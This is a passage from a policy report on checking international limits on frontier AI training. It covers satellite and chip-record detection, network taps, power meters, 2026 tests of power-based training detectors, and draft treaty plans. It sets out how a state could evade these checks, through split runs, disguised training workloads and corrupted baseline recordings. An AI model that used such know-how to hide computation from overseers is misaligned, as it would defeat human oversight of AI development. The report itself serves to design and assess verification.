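10^27 / (4 × 10^14 × 7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 320,000

If each chip needs 1.4 kW, including its share of servers and cooling, the run draws about 450 MW, more than two and a half times the power of the computing equipment at Horinger. A run of 10^25 FLOP needs only 3,200 chips and 4.5 MW.

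The power figure depends on the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten use about 1 kW for each H100-equivalent, which would bring the larger run down to 320 MW. Huawei's chips at Horinger need about 2.1 kW for the same performance, before cooling, which would raise the run's power draw to about 675 MW. A Chinese violator would therefore be easier to detect if it used Chinese chips than if it used smuggled American ones.

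### Where buildings stop standing out

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, if nobody hides them. The table lists their size classes and the largest training run that each could complete in 90 days under the assumptions above.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Largest 90-day run | What makes it hard to find |
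| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | Little, unless the owner conceals it |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | Other data centres and factories draw as much power |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 3 × 10^24 FLOP | Hospitals and hotels use the same chillers |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 3 × 10^23 FLOP | It fits in a shipping container |

Cooling explains why the limit of detection is around 10 MW. A 10 MW facility may occupy only 2,000 square metres but needs large cooling towers or chiller plants. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so one on a 2,000-square-metre building is suspicious. A 1 MW facility can use ordinary air-cooled chillers.

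The 10 MW threshold is based mainly on results from software that Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite pictures. The software found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed four smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that one study cannot establish how small a site a determined intelligence agency could find. Some data centres above 10 MW are also hard to recognise. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard data centres, which can hold tens of thousands of AI chips, have no obvious cooling fans outside. Its analysts recognise them by comparing them with other Amazon buildings, which would not work for a violator that used its own designs.

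Electricity records would help find some sites that pictures miss, because a data centre, unlike most offices, draws nearly the same power day and night. But so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. The American government has counted 137 cryptocurrency mines, some of up to 500 MW, so even the 450 MW run would resemble something else on the grid. Outsiders would also need the utility's records, and a site with its own power plant might not appear in them.

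Koopmanschap and Barten think that a state trying to hide a site could conceal 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they consider 100,000 difficult and call their evidence on concealment thin. With 100,000 chips, a run of 10^27 FLOP would take about 290 days instead of 90, so a violator willing to wait that long might break even the limit that satellites can check best. With 10,000 chips, the same run would take almost eight years, but a run of 10^26 FLOP would take 290 days.

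### How efficiency wears away a threshold

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If the computation needed falls by a factor of three each year, a capability that needs a 450 MW training run today would need 150 MW after one year and 50 MW after two. If it falls by a factor of six each year, the same capability would need 12.5 MW after two years.

| Years from now | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year |
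| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 450 MW, 320,000 chips | 450 MW, 320,000 chips |
| 1 | 150 MW, 107,000 chips | 75 MW, 54,000 chips |
| 2 | 50 MW, 36,000 chips | 12.5 MW, 8,900 chips |
| 3 | 17 MW, 12,000 chips | 2 MW, 1,500 chips |

Koopmanschap and Barten say detection will get harder because requirements are falling, but they do not estimate how fast. The threefold and sixfold annual rates are both assumptions, and the result depends heavily on the rate. If requirements fall threefold a year, the run would fit within 100,000 chips after about 13 months and within 10,000 after a little over three years. If they fall sixfold a year, it would take 8 months and just under two years, respectively.

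Better chips further reduce the power a run needs. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months and the record for power every ten, which implies that computation per watt at the largest sites doubles roughly every two years. If the violator could buy the newest chips, the 50 MW run would need about 25 MW.

A treaty could keep up with gains in training efficiency by lowering its threshold. After two years, the threshold would have to fall from 10^27 FLOP to about 10^26 if efficiency triples each year, or to about 3 × 10^25 if it grows sixfold each year. But a lower threshold applies to smaller facilities, which are harder to find. If the threshold stays at 10^27, monitors can still check it, but after two years of threefold gains a legal run could produce a model that takes 9 × 10^27 FLOP to train today.

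The damage depends on what the limit is for. If governments want to keep a particular capability, such as designing pathogens, out of everyone's reach, a compute threshold will work for a few years at most. If they want to stop either side from getting far ahead, the prospects are better, because the largest runs have been growing and may soon use too many chips to hide in one place. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that the largest run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100-class chips.

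### What a satellite cannot see

Images of a data centre do not show what it is computing. At the assumed speed, the 81,000 H100-equivalents at Horinger could complete a 10^27 run in just under a year, or a 10^25 run in less than four days. From outside, the shorter run would look like normal operation. According to Epoch AI, the average power draw of AI data centres is typically 60% to 80% of capacity, so steady full power might attract attention, but a popular commercial service could also cause it. The number and type of chips are hard to determine from satellite images, as Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024.

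Satellites also cannot identify a data centre's customers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government cannot know how China uses computing power unless it requires providers to identify their customers, as banks must. Without that requirement, a Chinese developer could rent chips in a third country, and satellite images would show a foreign company's well-known building.

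A violator could also divide one run among several sites. *Import AI 398* (Clark, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind method that needs about a hundredth of the usual data traffic between sites. The 10^27 run would fit into 32 sites of 10,000 chips, each at the edge of what satellites can find. But more sites mean more staff, suppliers and power connections. If each site had a 5% chance of exposure, independently of the others, the chance that at least one was exposed would be 81%. Dividing the run among 320 sites would lower that chance only if each site's chance fell below about 0.5%.

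Developers can also improve a model after its main training run, by training it further on selected examples or letting it compute for longer on each question. Neither needs a new building, so a government that relied on satellites could not limit either one. Koopmanschap and Barten compare draft treaties, one of which bars further training above 10^23 FLOP, but a hundred chips in a single shipping container could do that much in a month. Wasil and colleagues leave the detection of forbidden uses of finished models to future research.

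### Chip records and people who know

Chip records can reveal data centres that pictures miss, because a hidden data centre still needs chips. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI figures that assign 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Chinese owners hold about 1.1 million of the remaining 4.5 million, and the rest belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of these, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

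A million chips would be enough for three training runs of 10^27 FLOP at once. A single site holding all of them would nearly match Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, so a violator would have to spread them across several sites to avoid detection.

But the 15.7 million figure is an estimate of purchases, and nobody has traced those chips to particular buildings. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip owners describes how analysts combine Nvidia's statements about its largest customers with outside estimates and the customers' capital spending. A 1% error in the world total is about 200,000 chips, enough to complete the forbidden run in 145 days, so public figures like these cannot rule out a violation. Governments could get better figures by demanding sales and shipping records from Nvidia, TSMC and the three firms that make the fast memory for advanced AI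 chips. That would require new laws or agreements, but no new technology.

Data centres need specialised equipment besides chips, and its suppliers also keep records. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, proposes using these records to find undeclared sites. It adds that informants and records of who has held each chip could still work if a developer spread its work over small clusters. These sources are most useful for finding sites that satellites miss.

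American financial regulators have had some success with paying informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. Three people shared $83 million for exposing the misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch, which led to a $415 million settlement in 2016. Those informants had legal protection, but an engineer at a secret Chinese laboratory would not, and the laboratory might stop its staff from contacting anyone abroad. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors regularly interview employees, but this needs the host government's consent. Informants may also come forward too late. Even the huge Soviet biological weapons programme stayed secret for some sixteen years, and a delay of just one year would be too long to catch a 90-day training run, unless someone also reported the site while it was being built.

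Intercepted communications are harder to assess from public sources. The heavy data traffic of a training run stays inside the data centre, and Koopmanschap and Barten think a careful operator could eliminate the little that leaves it. But spies may be able to get inside. Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, warn that American and Chinese companies now rent space in the same buildings, where an intruder could plant a device without hacking anything. Intelligence agencies keep secret what they already know about other countries' laboratories, so public studies may understate what governments can detect.

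### Whether the intelligence gains or loses value

Some of this intelligence becomes more useful with time. Years of earlier pictures helped American analysts spot changes at Soviet missile bases, and an archive of Chinese construction sites would help in the same way. Some evidence is also available only briefly. The Federation of American Scientists points out that pictures taken before a data hall's roof goes on may show how many rows of equipment the hall will hold.

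Chip records are less useful if nobody keeps them from the start. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported a world stock of just over 15 million in January 2026, and by July Koopmanschap and Barten were using 20.2 million. If the stock grows by 10 million a year and 5% of the new chips go untracked, each year's delay adds 500,000 untracked chips, more than the 10^27 run requires. If governments tracked every new chip, they would need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began. The United States and its allies could start much of this tracking without China's agreement, because the main suppliers are on their territory.

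Chinese-made chips are the obvious gap, since they don't appear in TSMC's records. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 80,000 in 2027. But a shortage of fast memory limits how many AI chips Huawei can finish. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. Supply records should therefore cover most of the world's computing power for at least a few more years, though a much smaller share of China's.

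Estimates of what a known site can do go out of date quickly. In 2026 Horinger needs almost a year to complete a 10^27 FLOP training run. If training becomes three times as efficient every year, by 2028 the same chips could produce an equally capable model in about 40 days. Even a government that knew the location of every Chinese data centre would have to revise its estimate for each one every few months, and it would need informants or inspectors who understood the latest training methods to do so.

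## How far the missing verification tools are from use

From satellites and chip records, Washington can learn where a Chinese data centre stands and roughly how much computing power it has, but not what the chips are computing. Engineers have designed several tools to find that out, including devices that they could attach to chips already in use, and in 2026 they began testing some of these devices on a small scale. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of its verification research, published in March 2026, inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and setting up cameras "almost immediately", but hardware that reports on a chip's work and resists tampering by a determined state does not exist yet.

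### What each tool would do

The simplest tool checks where a chip is. Trusted servers send the chip a message and time its reply. A signal in an optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away, allowing for the round trip. A slow reply proves little, because networks cause delays. But if a chip sold to a buyer in Singapore never replies quickly to a server there, somebody has probably moved it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) notes that nobody yet uses this check to enforce export controls, although existing technology could support it. The paper suggests using export enforcement to try out tools that a treaty might need later. The check would help less with chips that China holds legally, because reply times can show which region a chip is in but not which building. Each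 chip also proves its identity with a secret key, and MIRI warns that current chips cannot protect the key from a well-resourced state, which could then fake the chip's location.

Chips could also keep records of their own work. Many already have secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved software, and some have confidential computing, which shields data from the rest of the machine while the chip processes it. Records that neither side could alter would directly expose forbidden training on a declared chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, the study by Baker and colleagues, rates this as the approach that could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but says it faces severe security problems. American inspectors would have to trust chips designed by Huawei, and Chinese inspectors would have to trust chips designed by Nvidia.

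Several designers would therefore leave the chips alone and monitor the cables. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device called a network tap on every wire between a group of chips and the outside world. Taps could also sit inside the data centre, as Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, points out. His working paper for MIRI, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, combines taps with re-running samples of the declared work:

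1. The taps copy the traffic and compute a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the original.
2. The inspecting state receives only the fingerprints, and the operator keeps the traffic.
3. Later the inspectors pick fingerprints at random and ask for the originals. If the operator has changed or deleted a record, it cannot produce one that matches.
4. The originals go into a sealed group of computers, which repeat the declared work and compare the results with the record.
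5. The sealed computers release only an answer in a form that both sides agreed on beforehand.

The taps would expose jobs the operator left out of its declaration, because their traffic would match no declared job. Re-running would expose false declarations, such as a claim that the operator is serving customers with an approved model when it is using another one.

Checking random samples reduces the work of auditing. If an operator falsifies 5% of its records, an auditor who checks 100 at random has a 99% chance of picking at least one false record. If the operator falsifies one record in a thousand, the auditor needs about 4,600 checks for the same chance. Cankaya expects a working system to screen millions of jobs a day, so neither sample would be a burden.

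Deciding what a mismatch means is harder. If hardware faults made an honest record fail the check once in 100,000 times, a million checks a day would produce ten unexplained failures. Cankaya warns that deterrence weakens if violators can blame every anomaly on a malfunction, and that the agreement will collapse if inspectors treat every malfunction as cheating. He wants both sides to agree in advance on an investigation that becomes more intrusive at each stage and always ends with a finding of error or malice, but he has not worked out how it would always reach one.

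Power meters are meant to detect hidden jobs running alongside the declared ones. The inspecting state owns the meter and clamps it to the supply cable, out of the operator's control. Inspectors calculate how much energy the declared jobs should have used and check whether the building used more. Together with the tap records, the meter readings provide a form of compute accounting for one building rather than for all the world's chips.

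A jointly trusted data centre would let both sides compare secrets without showing them to each other. *AI Verification* (Harack 2026) describes a neutral site that both governments oversee. The inspected state brings its model or records there, and the fingerprints show that it has not substituted others, such as a weaker model than the one it uses. The inspectors bring their tests, which may also be secret, because a test of a model's knowledge of biological weapons contains some of that knowledge, and because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass. OpenMined, a nonprofit, has run a small version with the British government's AI Security Institute and Anthropic. They inspected one another's code and ran it on private data, using confidential computing, but none of the three was trying to steal the others' secrets.

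| Tool | Cheating it is meant to expose | What is still missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Location reports | Moving chips to another country | Keys that a state cannot extract |
| Usage records on the chip | Forbidden work on a declared chip | Chips that both sides trust |
| Network taps | Jobs left out of the declaration | Tested devices and proof of correct installation |
| Re-running samples | False descriptions of declared jobs | Secure servers and attempts to defeat them |
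| Power meters | Extra work beside declared jobs | Tight estimates of how much energy the work should use |
| Trusted data centre | Substituted models, training to the test | A site that both states can secure |

All these tools apply to declared sites, except the location check, which works only on chips equipped for it. Inspectors would still need other ways to find undeclared chips, and a violator that expected good monitoring at its declared sites would have more reason to build a secret site.

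### What the assessments assume

*Verification for International AI Governance*, the Oxford Martin report of July 2025, gives the most optimistic dated estimate. It concludes that rules on data-centre computations could not be verified when it was written but could be after five years of serious effort, and its summary says "within a few years". One scheme it considers workable would need special-purpose verification hardware in data centres and a data centre that both sides had verified.

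The Oxford researchers made four pessimistic assumptions: developers can spread training over many small sites with little loss, better algorithms make a given amount of computation far more productive, armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and a treaty has to cover that secret work. Verification would be easier if a treaty exempted military systems or if the largest training runs stayed in a few huge buildings. Their estimate is therefore cautious about technology, but they also assumed that governments would pay for the work and cooperate on it for several years.

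*Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives no date for when verification tools will be ready. Baker and his colleagues interviewed 18 experts and described six layers of verification for rules on work that uses thousands of chips for several months. Three layers are technical: security features in chips, network taps, and power meters or similar sensors. The other three are national intelligence, whistleblowers and staff interviews. In its full form, each layer could verify compliance alone, so a violator would have to defeat all six. But the researchers expect that violators could circumvent the technical layers until engineers solve a long list of problems. The personnel layers need little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work if staff were loyal or frightened.

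The six layers are also not fully independent. Taps and power meters would both depend on secure computers to re-run samples and on guards to keep the operator away from the equipment. If the three technical layers each missed 30% of violations independently, only 2.7% of violations would get past all three. But if one weakness in the building's security defeated both taps and meters, only the chips' own security features would remain, and 30% would get past them.

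*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, MIRI's November 2024 review by Scher and Thiergart, found that the vast majority of the approaches it covered needed years of research. The main exception was a second processor that would be attached to an existing chip and sealed in a case that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years. They also thought physical access to data centres could often replace the missing technology, so the timetable depends on how much access governments will allow.

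One of the tools they favoured needs little new technology. Inspectors would restrict how much data can flow in and out of a small group of chips, for example 128 chips with fast links to one another and a slow link to everything else. The slow link could carry text to and from customers, but not the much heavier traffic between chips training one model together.

Suppose the limit is one megabyte a second, or about 250,000 word fragments a second at four bytes each. Training a very large model across many such groups might mean exchanging a terabyte every ten seconds, which is 100,000 times the limit. A method that needed only a hundredth of the usual traffic, like the one from Google DeepMind, would still exceed the limit a thousandfold. A single group of 128 chips could complete only about 4 × 10^23 FLOP in 90 days, at the chip speed assumed earlier. These numbers are invented, and services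 that handle video would need a faster link, but the margin is wide. Inspectors would have to control the cabling, and governments would need to set aside other sites for permitted large runs, because these chips could no longer take part in them.

In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compared the feasibility of such mechanisms and reached a less hopeful conclusion. It found that most mechanisms close to ready help governments with monitoring or with enforcing their own rules. The ones a treaty would need most, such as a meter inside the chip and a way to prove how a developer trained a model, were still in research.

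Cankaya wants a quicker system, one that engineers can build from parts already on the market and install in weeks or months, at less than 10% of the cost of the chips it monitors and ideally less than 1%. These are his design requirements, and nobody has shown that a system can meet them. He calls the paper a draft and asks readers to find its mistakes. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya reports that researchers have mostly agreed on the outline of a first workable version, which would consist of devices added to existing data centres and a sealed group of computers to check the declared work.

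### What the tests of 2026 found

Researchers published several tests of power monitoring in the autumn of 2026. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, put a current probe on the supply cable of one Nvidia H200 chip. They recorded the current while the chip ran 17 models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, and trained software to distinguish training, everyday use of a model and other computing. The software was right 97% of the time on models that were not in its training data.

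Gargiulo and Kulp then tried to evade the software by disguising training in four ways. They tested it on each disguise after training it on the other three. It caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time, but the fourth only 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule raised that to at least 98%, but they wrote the rule after studying that disguise, and a government would not get to study a rival's disguise first. The disguises cut training speed by 28% to 69%.

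In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) did not need to anticipate disguises, because the method recorded one chip's supply current during permitted work and flagged everything that looked different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second samples that contained training, including training under five disguises, with a typical delay of three seconds. If the recordings of permitted work are incomplete, the monitor raises constant alarms and inspectors notice the fault. But if the operator corrupts the recordings, the monitor can miss hidden training without any sign of a fault. Inspectors would therefore have to secure the recording session as carefully as the monitoring itself.

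His monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate per chip, a data centre of 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. An operator training a large model would use thousands of chips at once, so inspectors could ignore isolated alarms, but nobody has yet tested such a rule on a large system.

A meter on the whole building would need much less equipment. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested a detector that looks for power rising and falling about once a second as thousands of chips alternate between computing and exchanging results. It found at least 96% of undisguised runs in five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The best disguise hid up to 73% of five-minute periods, but over a whole day the detector caught at least 87% of runs disguised this way. In small experiments, that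 disguise required 93% to 267% more computation to train an equally good model. With that much extra computation, a violator with 100,000 hidden chips would need about 560 to 1,060 days for a run of 10^27 FLOP, instead of 290.

These figures come from simulated data centres. The detector also responds to any other load with a rhythm similar to training. More importantly for a treaty, a compute threshold permits training below it, so detecting training at a site does not show a violation. The method would work best where the operator has promised to do no training.

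Measuring how much computation took place is harder than recognising training. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) studied how much hidden work a power meter could fail to rule out, using older Nvidia A100 chips. The energy an operation needs varies, so inspectors know only a range for what the declared work should have used, and hidden work can fit inside that range. The theoretical upper limit on hidden operations was 116% of the declared capacity, and experiments showed that an operator could hide at least 41%. The upper limit fell to 5.9% when inspectors could also re-run the declared work, under the tightest restrictions the study considered.

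In a known data centre of 100,000 H100-class chips, a violator left with the equivalent of 41% of the chips could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 70 days. With 5.9%, the same run would take about 16 months. The results for A100s may not carry over to newer chips, but they suggest that power meters need to be combined with re-running, one of the less mature tools.

Two companies are building complete systems. Amodo, an engineering firm that also hosted the chips in the single-chip experiments, is piloting network taps and re-running on a rack of H200s. The start-up Lucid Computing plans to fit its equipment to two servers with eight H100 chips each, at a government-funded research institute that will keep running its normal work (*Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*). The institute's team will attack the system, following a plan that Lucid is not allowed to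 review in advance, and will publish the results whether or not the system holds. Lucid aims to show where the chips are, how the institute uses them and which model is loaded. One target is to estimate computation from power use with an error of at most 10%.

Lucid calls this "not a treaty-grade verification stack". A run of 10^27 FLOP in 90 days would need about 320,000 chips, 20,000 times as many as the testbed has, and Lucid says nobody has solved the scaling problem. It also reports Amodo's grades for the field. Methods for re-running work have made good progress, but the security of the servers that would do it, the installation of taps and the physical protection of sites are behind schedule. Test attacks on re-running systems have not started. These grades agree with the academic tests, though companies that need funding have a reason to point out gaps. Researchers have attacked parts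 of the system in the laboratory, but nobody has published an attack on a complete one.

### Tool timetables and AI forecasts

OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), found that respondents expected much slower progress. The median expert put artificial general intelligence at 2050, and the median "superforecaster", a person with a strong record of prediction, put it at 2047. Both dates are conditional on its arriving before 2100.

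| Milestone | Date | Assumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lucid's 16-chip system built and attacked | Spring 2028 | 18 months of work from autumn 2026 |
| OpenAI's automated AI researcher | March 2028 | OpenAI meets its target |
| MIRI's add-on security processor designed and tested | Late 2028 | Two years from late 2026 |
| Oxford's verifiable rules for data centres | Late 2031 | Five years of serious effort from late 2026 |
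| Artificial general intelligence | 2047–2050 | Median forecasts, if it arrives before 2100 |

If OpenAI is right, a government that waits for the Oxford timetable will have no limits for more than three years after AI systems begin to do AI research on their own. Even a successful test of 16 chips would come at about the same time as the automated researcher. Waiting would then mean accepting an unrestrained race through the period that most worries the signers of "Pacing the Frontier". If the slower forecasters are right, waiting until 2031 would do little harm. Governments would have 15 years or more to use good tools, and would avoid a weak agreement that might discredit later ones.

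The two dates refer to different things. OpenAI's is its own target for automating AI research, and the company benefits when investors believe it. The median forecast is for AI that beats nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is much harder. A person could consistently expect automated research in 2030 and general intelligence in 2050.

A government that is unsure can still compare the two mistakes. Let q be the probability that dangerous automation arrives before the tools, B the benefit of having an imperfect limit in that case, and K the cost of adopting one too early in the other case. Starting now is better when

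q × B > (1 − q) × K

The benefit of an early limit, B, has to be more than four times its drawbacks if q is 20%, but only greater than its drawbacks if q is 50%. B accounts for cheating, so it will be small if the first limit is checked so weakly that a rival can easily break it. Someone who thinks partly checked limits fail will therefore prefer to wait even if automation comes soon.

The tools' timetable is also not fixed. If a well-funded team had begun when Scher and Thiergart wrote, the two years they estimated for one design would have ended in November 2026. Work that takes five years of serious effort would take ten if governments provided half the effort. Meanwhile, the number of chips to equip is growing, and at the ten million a year assumed earlier, it would reach about 75 million by the end of 2031. Future AI systems might help engineers design and test the tools faster, but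 they would also help attackers, and Cankaya already assumes that the attackers are states with AI-assisted hackers.

Most of these tools are also designed to check large computations, while OpenAI's target concerns research, which can use much smaller ones. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check limits on research, including whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training code, but notes that some are not ready and others may prove undesirable. A government worried mainly about automated research could wait for every tool in the Oxford plan and still lack a good way to check the limit it wanted.

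### What engineers cannot decide

Tests of power monitoring do not establish whether verification is good enough. The detector for whole buildings caught 87% of disguised runs in a day. By the deterrence condition from bargaining theory, that rate would deter a violator as long as its gain was less than 6.7 times its loss. But engineers can measure detection only for the disguises they have tried, and a state could secretly test its own on a copy of the equipment and use only those that worked. Engineers also cannot measure the gain or the loss, which depend on what a secret model would achieve and how other governments would react.

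The 5.9% limit on hidden work raises the same difficulty. A government that fears a rival's model ten times larger than its own might accept it, while one that fears a small, efficient model capable of designing a pathogen might not. Cankaya leaves open how much evasion would matter, including whether one covert run would defeat a treaty or several. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* likewise says that proving a developer stayed below a threshold does not show that the threshold addresses the danger. The Oxford report discusses the level of certainty inspectors need under the heading of political options, alongside such questions as who should own the neutral data centre.

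The inspected state also takes a risk, because the equipment might leak its secrets. Harack thinks existing confidential computing is good enough to begin verifying commercial models, but that it would be foolhardy to rely on it if the United States or China tried hard to break it. An American official could accept that risk for a company's chatbot but refuse it for a model the army uses, even though the engineering would be the same.

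A tool that works can also be unusable for legal, commercial or sovereignty reasons. Koopmanschap and Barten assessed only whether their enforcement methods were technically feasible, and left those problems out. Network taps might be ready in 2028, but Microsoft would need a legal basis, and probably an order from the US government, to let Chinese officials install them in its buildings.

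## Plans for starting with limits that are only partly verifiable

Network taps and tamper-proof chips may be years away, so people who want limits sooner have planned around inspectors, satellites and trade records. Three plans would each impose a limit using these methods. Other proposals start with talks and tools, and leave limits for later or to each government separately. Readers can check whether a plan's steps fit together and whether any of them needs a device that doesn't exist yet, but they can't tell from the plan whether Washington and Beijing would take those steps or whether inspectors would catch a violator.

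| Plan | What it limits | Who checks | How long it lasts | How it tightens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole-lab inspection | AI systems that do AI research on their own, and further training of existing models | American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's companies | No fixed term | Governments add better tools |
| Interim deal | Training in the largest data centres | Spies, satellites, inspectors | About three months | A fuller deal replaces it |
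| MIRI's draft agreement | Training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and some research | Inspectors, a joint technical body, intelligence services | No end date | The technical body can lower the thresholds |
| Preparation without a limit | Nothing yet | Nobody yet | Until officials see a danger they have defined in advance | A limit takes effect |
| Safety measures in parallel | Whatever each government chooses at home | Each government at home | No fixed term | Each government decides |

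### Inspectors inside the laboratories

Under whole-lab inspection, the American and Chinese governments would each send inspectors into the other country's AI companies. The inspectors could read the companies' internal messages, work logs, code and records of computer use, but could not change anything. They would also work beside the staff, question them and walk through the data centres. AI Frontiers argues that much of this information already exists, because AI companies log their experiments and most record employees' screens and keystrokes as training data.

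The commentators want inspectors to enforce limits that nobody could check by counting chips. To stop AI systems from designing their successors, inspectors would examine the jobs that use the most computing power and judge whether they were research on more capable models. Inspectors could also cap how long AI agents may work without a person and how much computing power a company uses to run models for itself. For post-training, the training a model gets after its main run, they would measure how much each round improved the model, and might allow it only in approved fields such as medicine. Some of these rules are much easier to check than others, since inspectors can see from a log when an agent started and stopped but have to understand an experiment to tell whether it was forbidden research.

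The companies are small enough to make this plausible. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the MIRI draft, notes that 199 people signed DeepSeek's paper on its V3 model and that OpenAI listed 470 contributors to GPT-5. Twenty inspectors at DeepSeek would each have about ten authors to monitor. But a secret project could be just as small. If Beijing moved two hundred researchers to a military institute, inspectors who read every message at DeepSeek would learn only that some researchers had left.

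The commentators would search for hidden projects by auditing chip makers and comparing their output with the chips laboratories declare. They think this would let both countries measure the number of chips "confidently". Public estimates leave about a million chips unaccounted for, and MIRI thinks smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

Inspectors would also depend on logs that the inspected company keeps. AI Frontiers suggests that they use the company's own AI agents, or outside ones they trust, to search the logs for violations. Outside agents would be safer, since a dishonest company could tamper with its own, but neither kind could find an experiment that nobody logged. To detect one, inspectors would have to compare the logs with electricity use and chip counts, which brings back the problem of measuring hidden work inside a known building.

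Resident inspectors are common within one country, and American regulators keep two at every commercial nuclear power plant. The precedents for inspections between rivals are narrower than AI Frontiers implies when it cites rivals counting warheads on each other's bases. At the Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk, Americans could weigh and sometimes X-ray vehicles at the gate but could not enter the factory.

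If either country refused the inspectors or later expelled them, the commentators propose falling back on export controls, sabotage of chip suppliers and cyberattacks on training runs. Those threats would make cheating riskier, but they would also give each side a reason to suspect that the other's inspectors were looking for targets, which was Iraq's complaint in the 1990s.

### A deal for three months

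The interim deal is a plan for an emergency. Its advocates imagine a president who fears that AI will slip out of human control and summons the heads of the AI companies and his security advisers. They expect the following days to resemble the Cuban Missile Crisis, which about fifteen people managed over thirteen days. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, took three years to negotiate and two more to enter into force. In a crisis, officials would use methods they already trusted and would have no time to learn unfamiliar ones, such as network taps.

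Washington would take two to four weeks to reach a first deal. The president would ask the leading American companies to sign a voluntary charter that said what they would not do and how they would check on one another. The United States could begin alone because it is ahead, but the advocates do not want it to go far without China. For about three months under this deal, development would continue, but governments would put strict requirements on the few data centres large enough to train a system capable of recursive self-improvement. Spies, satellites and inspectors would watch those buildings. Meanwhile the American government would spend heavily on verification, in a programme modelled on Operation Warp Speed, its crash programme for Covid vaccines. A longer deal with more countries would follow.

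By the advocates' count, fewer than a hundred people work full time on verifying frontier AI, and they expect a crisis to multiply that number by a hundred or a thousand. They would therefore have researchers leave the most sophisticated hardware for later and first prepare what a government could use in the first week of a crisis, such as chip records, thermal images and rules for inspections. This advice holds even if no crisis comes.

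The best precedent is the nuclear test moratorium of 1958, which began within months of Eisenhower's offer and without an agreed way to verify compliance. It lasted far longer than the interim deal would need to, but negotiators did not finish a full test ban in that time.

Three months is also short by the engineers' timetables. Lucid's test of 16 chips should take 18 months, so the parties would have to renew the deal five times before the test ended. Extra money would speed up some of this work, though attackers would still need time to try to break each system. Chips would also accumulate during the delay. At ten million H100-equivalents a year, three months would add 2.5 million, almost eight times what a 90-day run of 10^27 FLOP needs. The first run after the deal expired could therefore be much larger than the one it had delayed. The advocates raise this problem and ask who would decide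 when the delay ends, but they don't resolve either issue.

### MIRI's draft agreement

The MIRI draft is the strictest of the plans and the only one with numbers and legal text. The United States and China would lead a coalition that aims to include every country, and all members would follow the same thresholds.

| Activity | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Training run below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
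| Training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing |
| Training run above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Post-training run above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Chips with more combined power than 16 H100s | Must be in a declared, monitored building |

The ban would start at 10^24 FLOP, a third of the computation that DeepSeek used for V3. MIRI counted between 50 and 100 existing models above that threshold. It set the threshold low because nobody can predict a model's abilities before training, and to leave a margin for better algorithms. But the low threshold also makes cheating easier. At the chip speed assumed earlier, a violator could finish a run that size in 90 days with about 320 chips drawing roughly 450 kilowatts, and satellites would have little chance of finding such a small site.

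The threshold is only as reliable as the chip records. Governments would register the largest groups of chips on the first day and work down to the small ones. MIRI calculates how long a group of each size would need to complete a banned training run.

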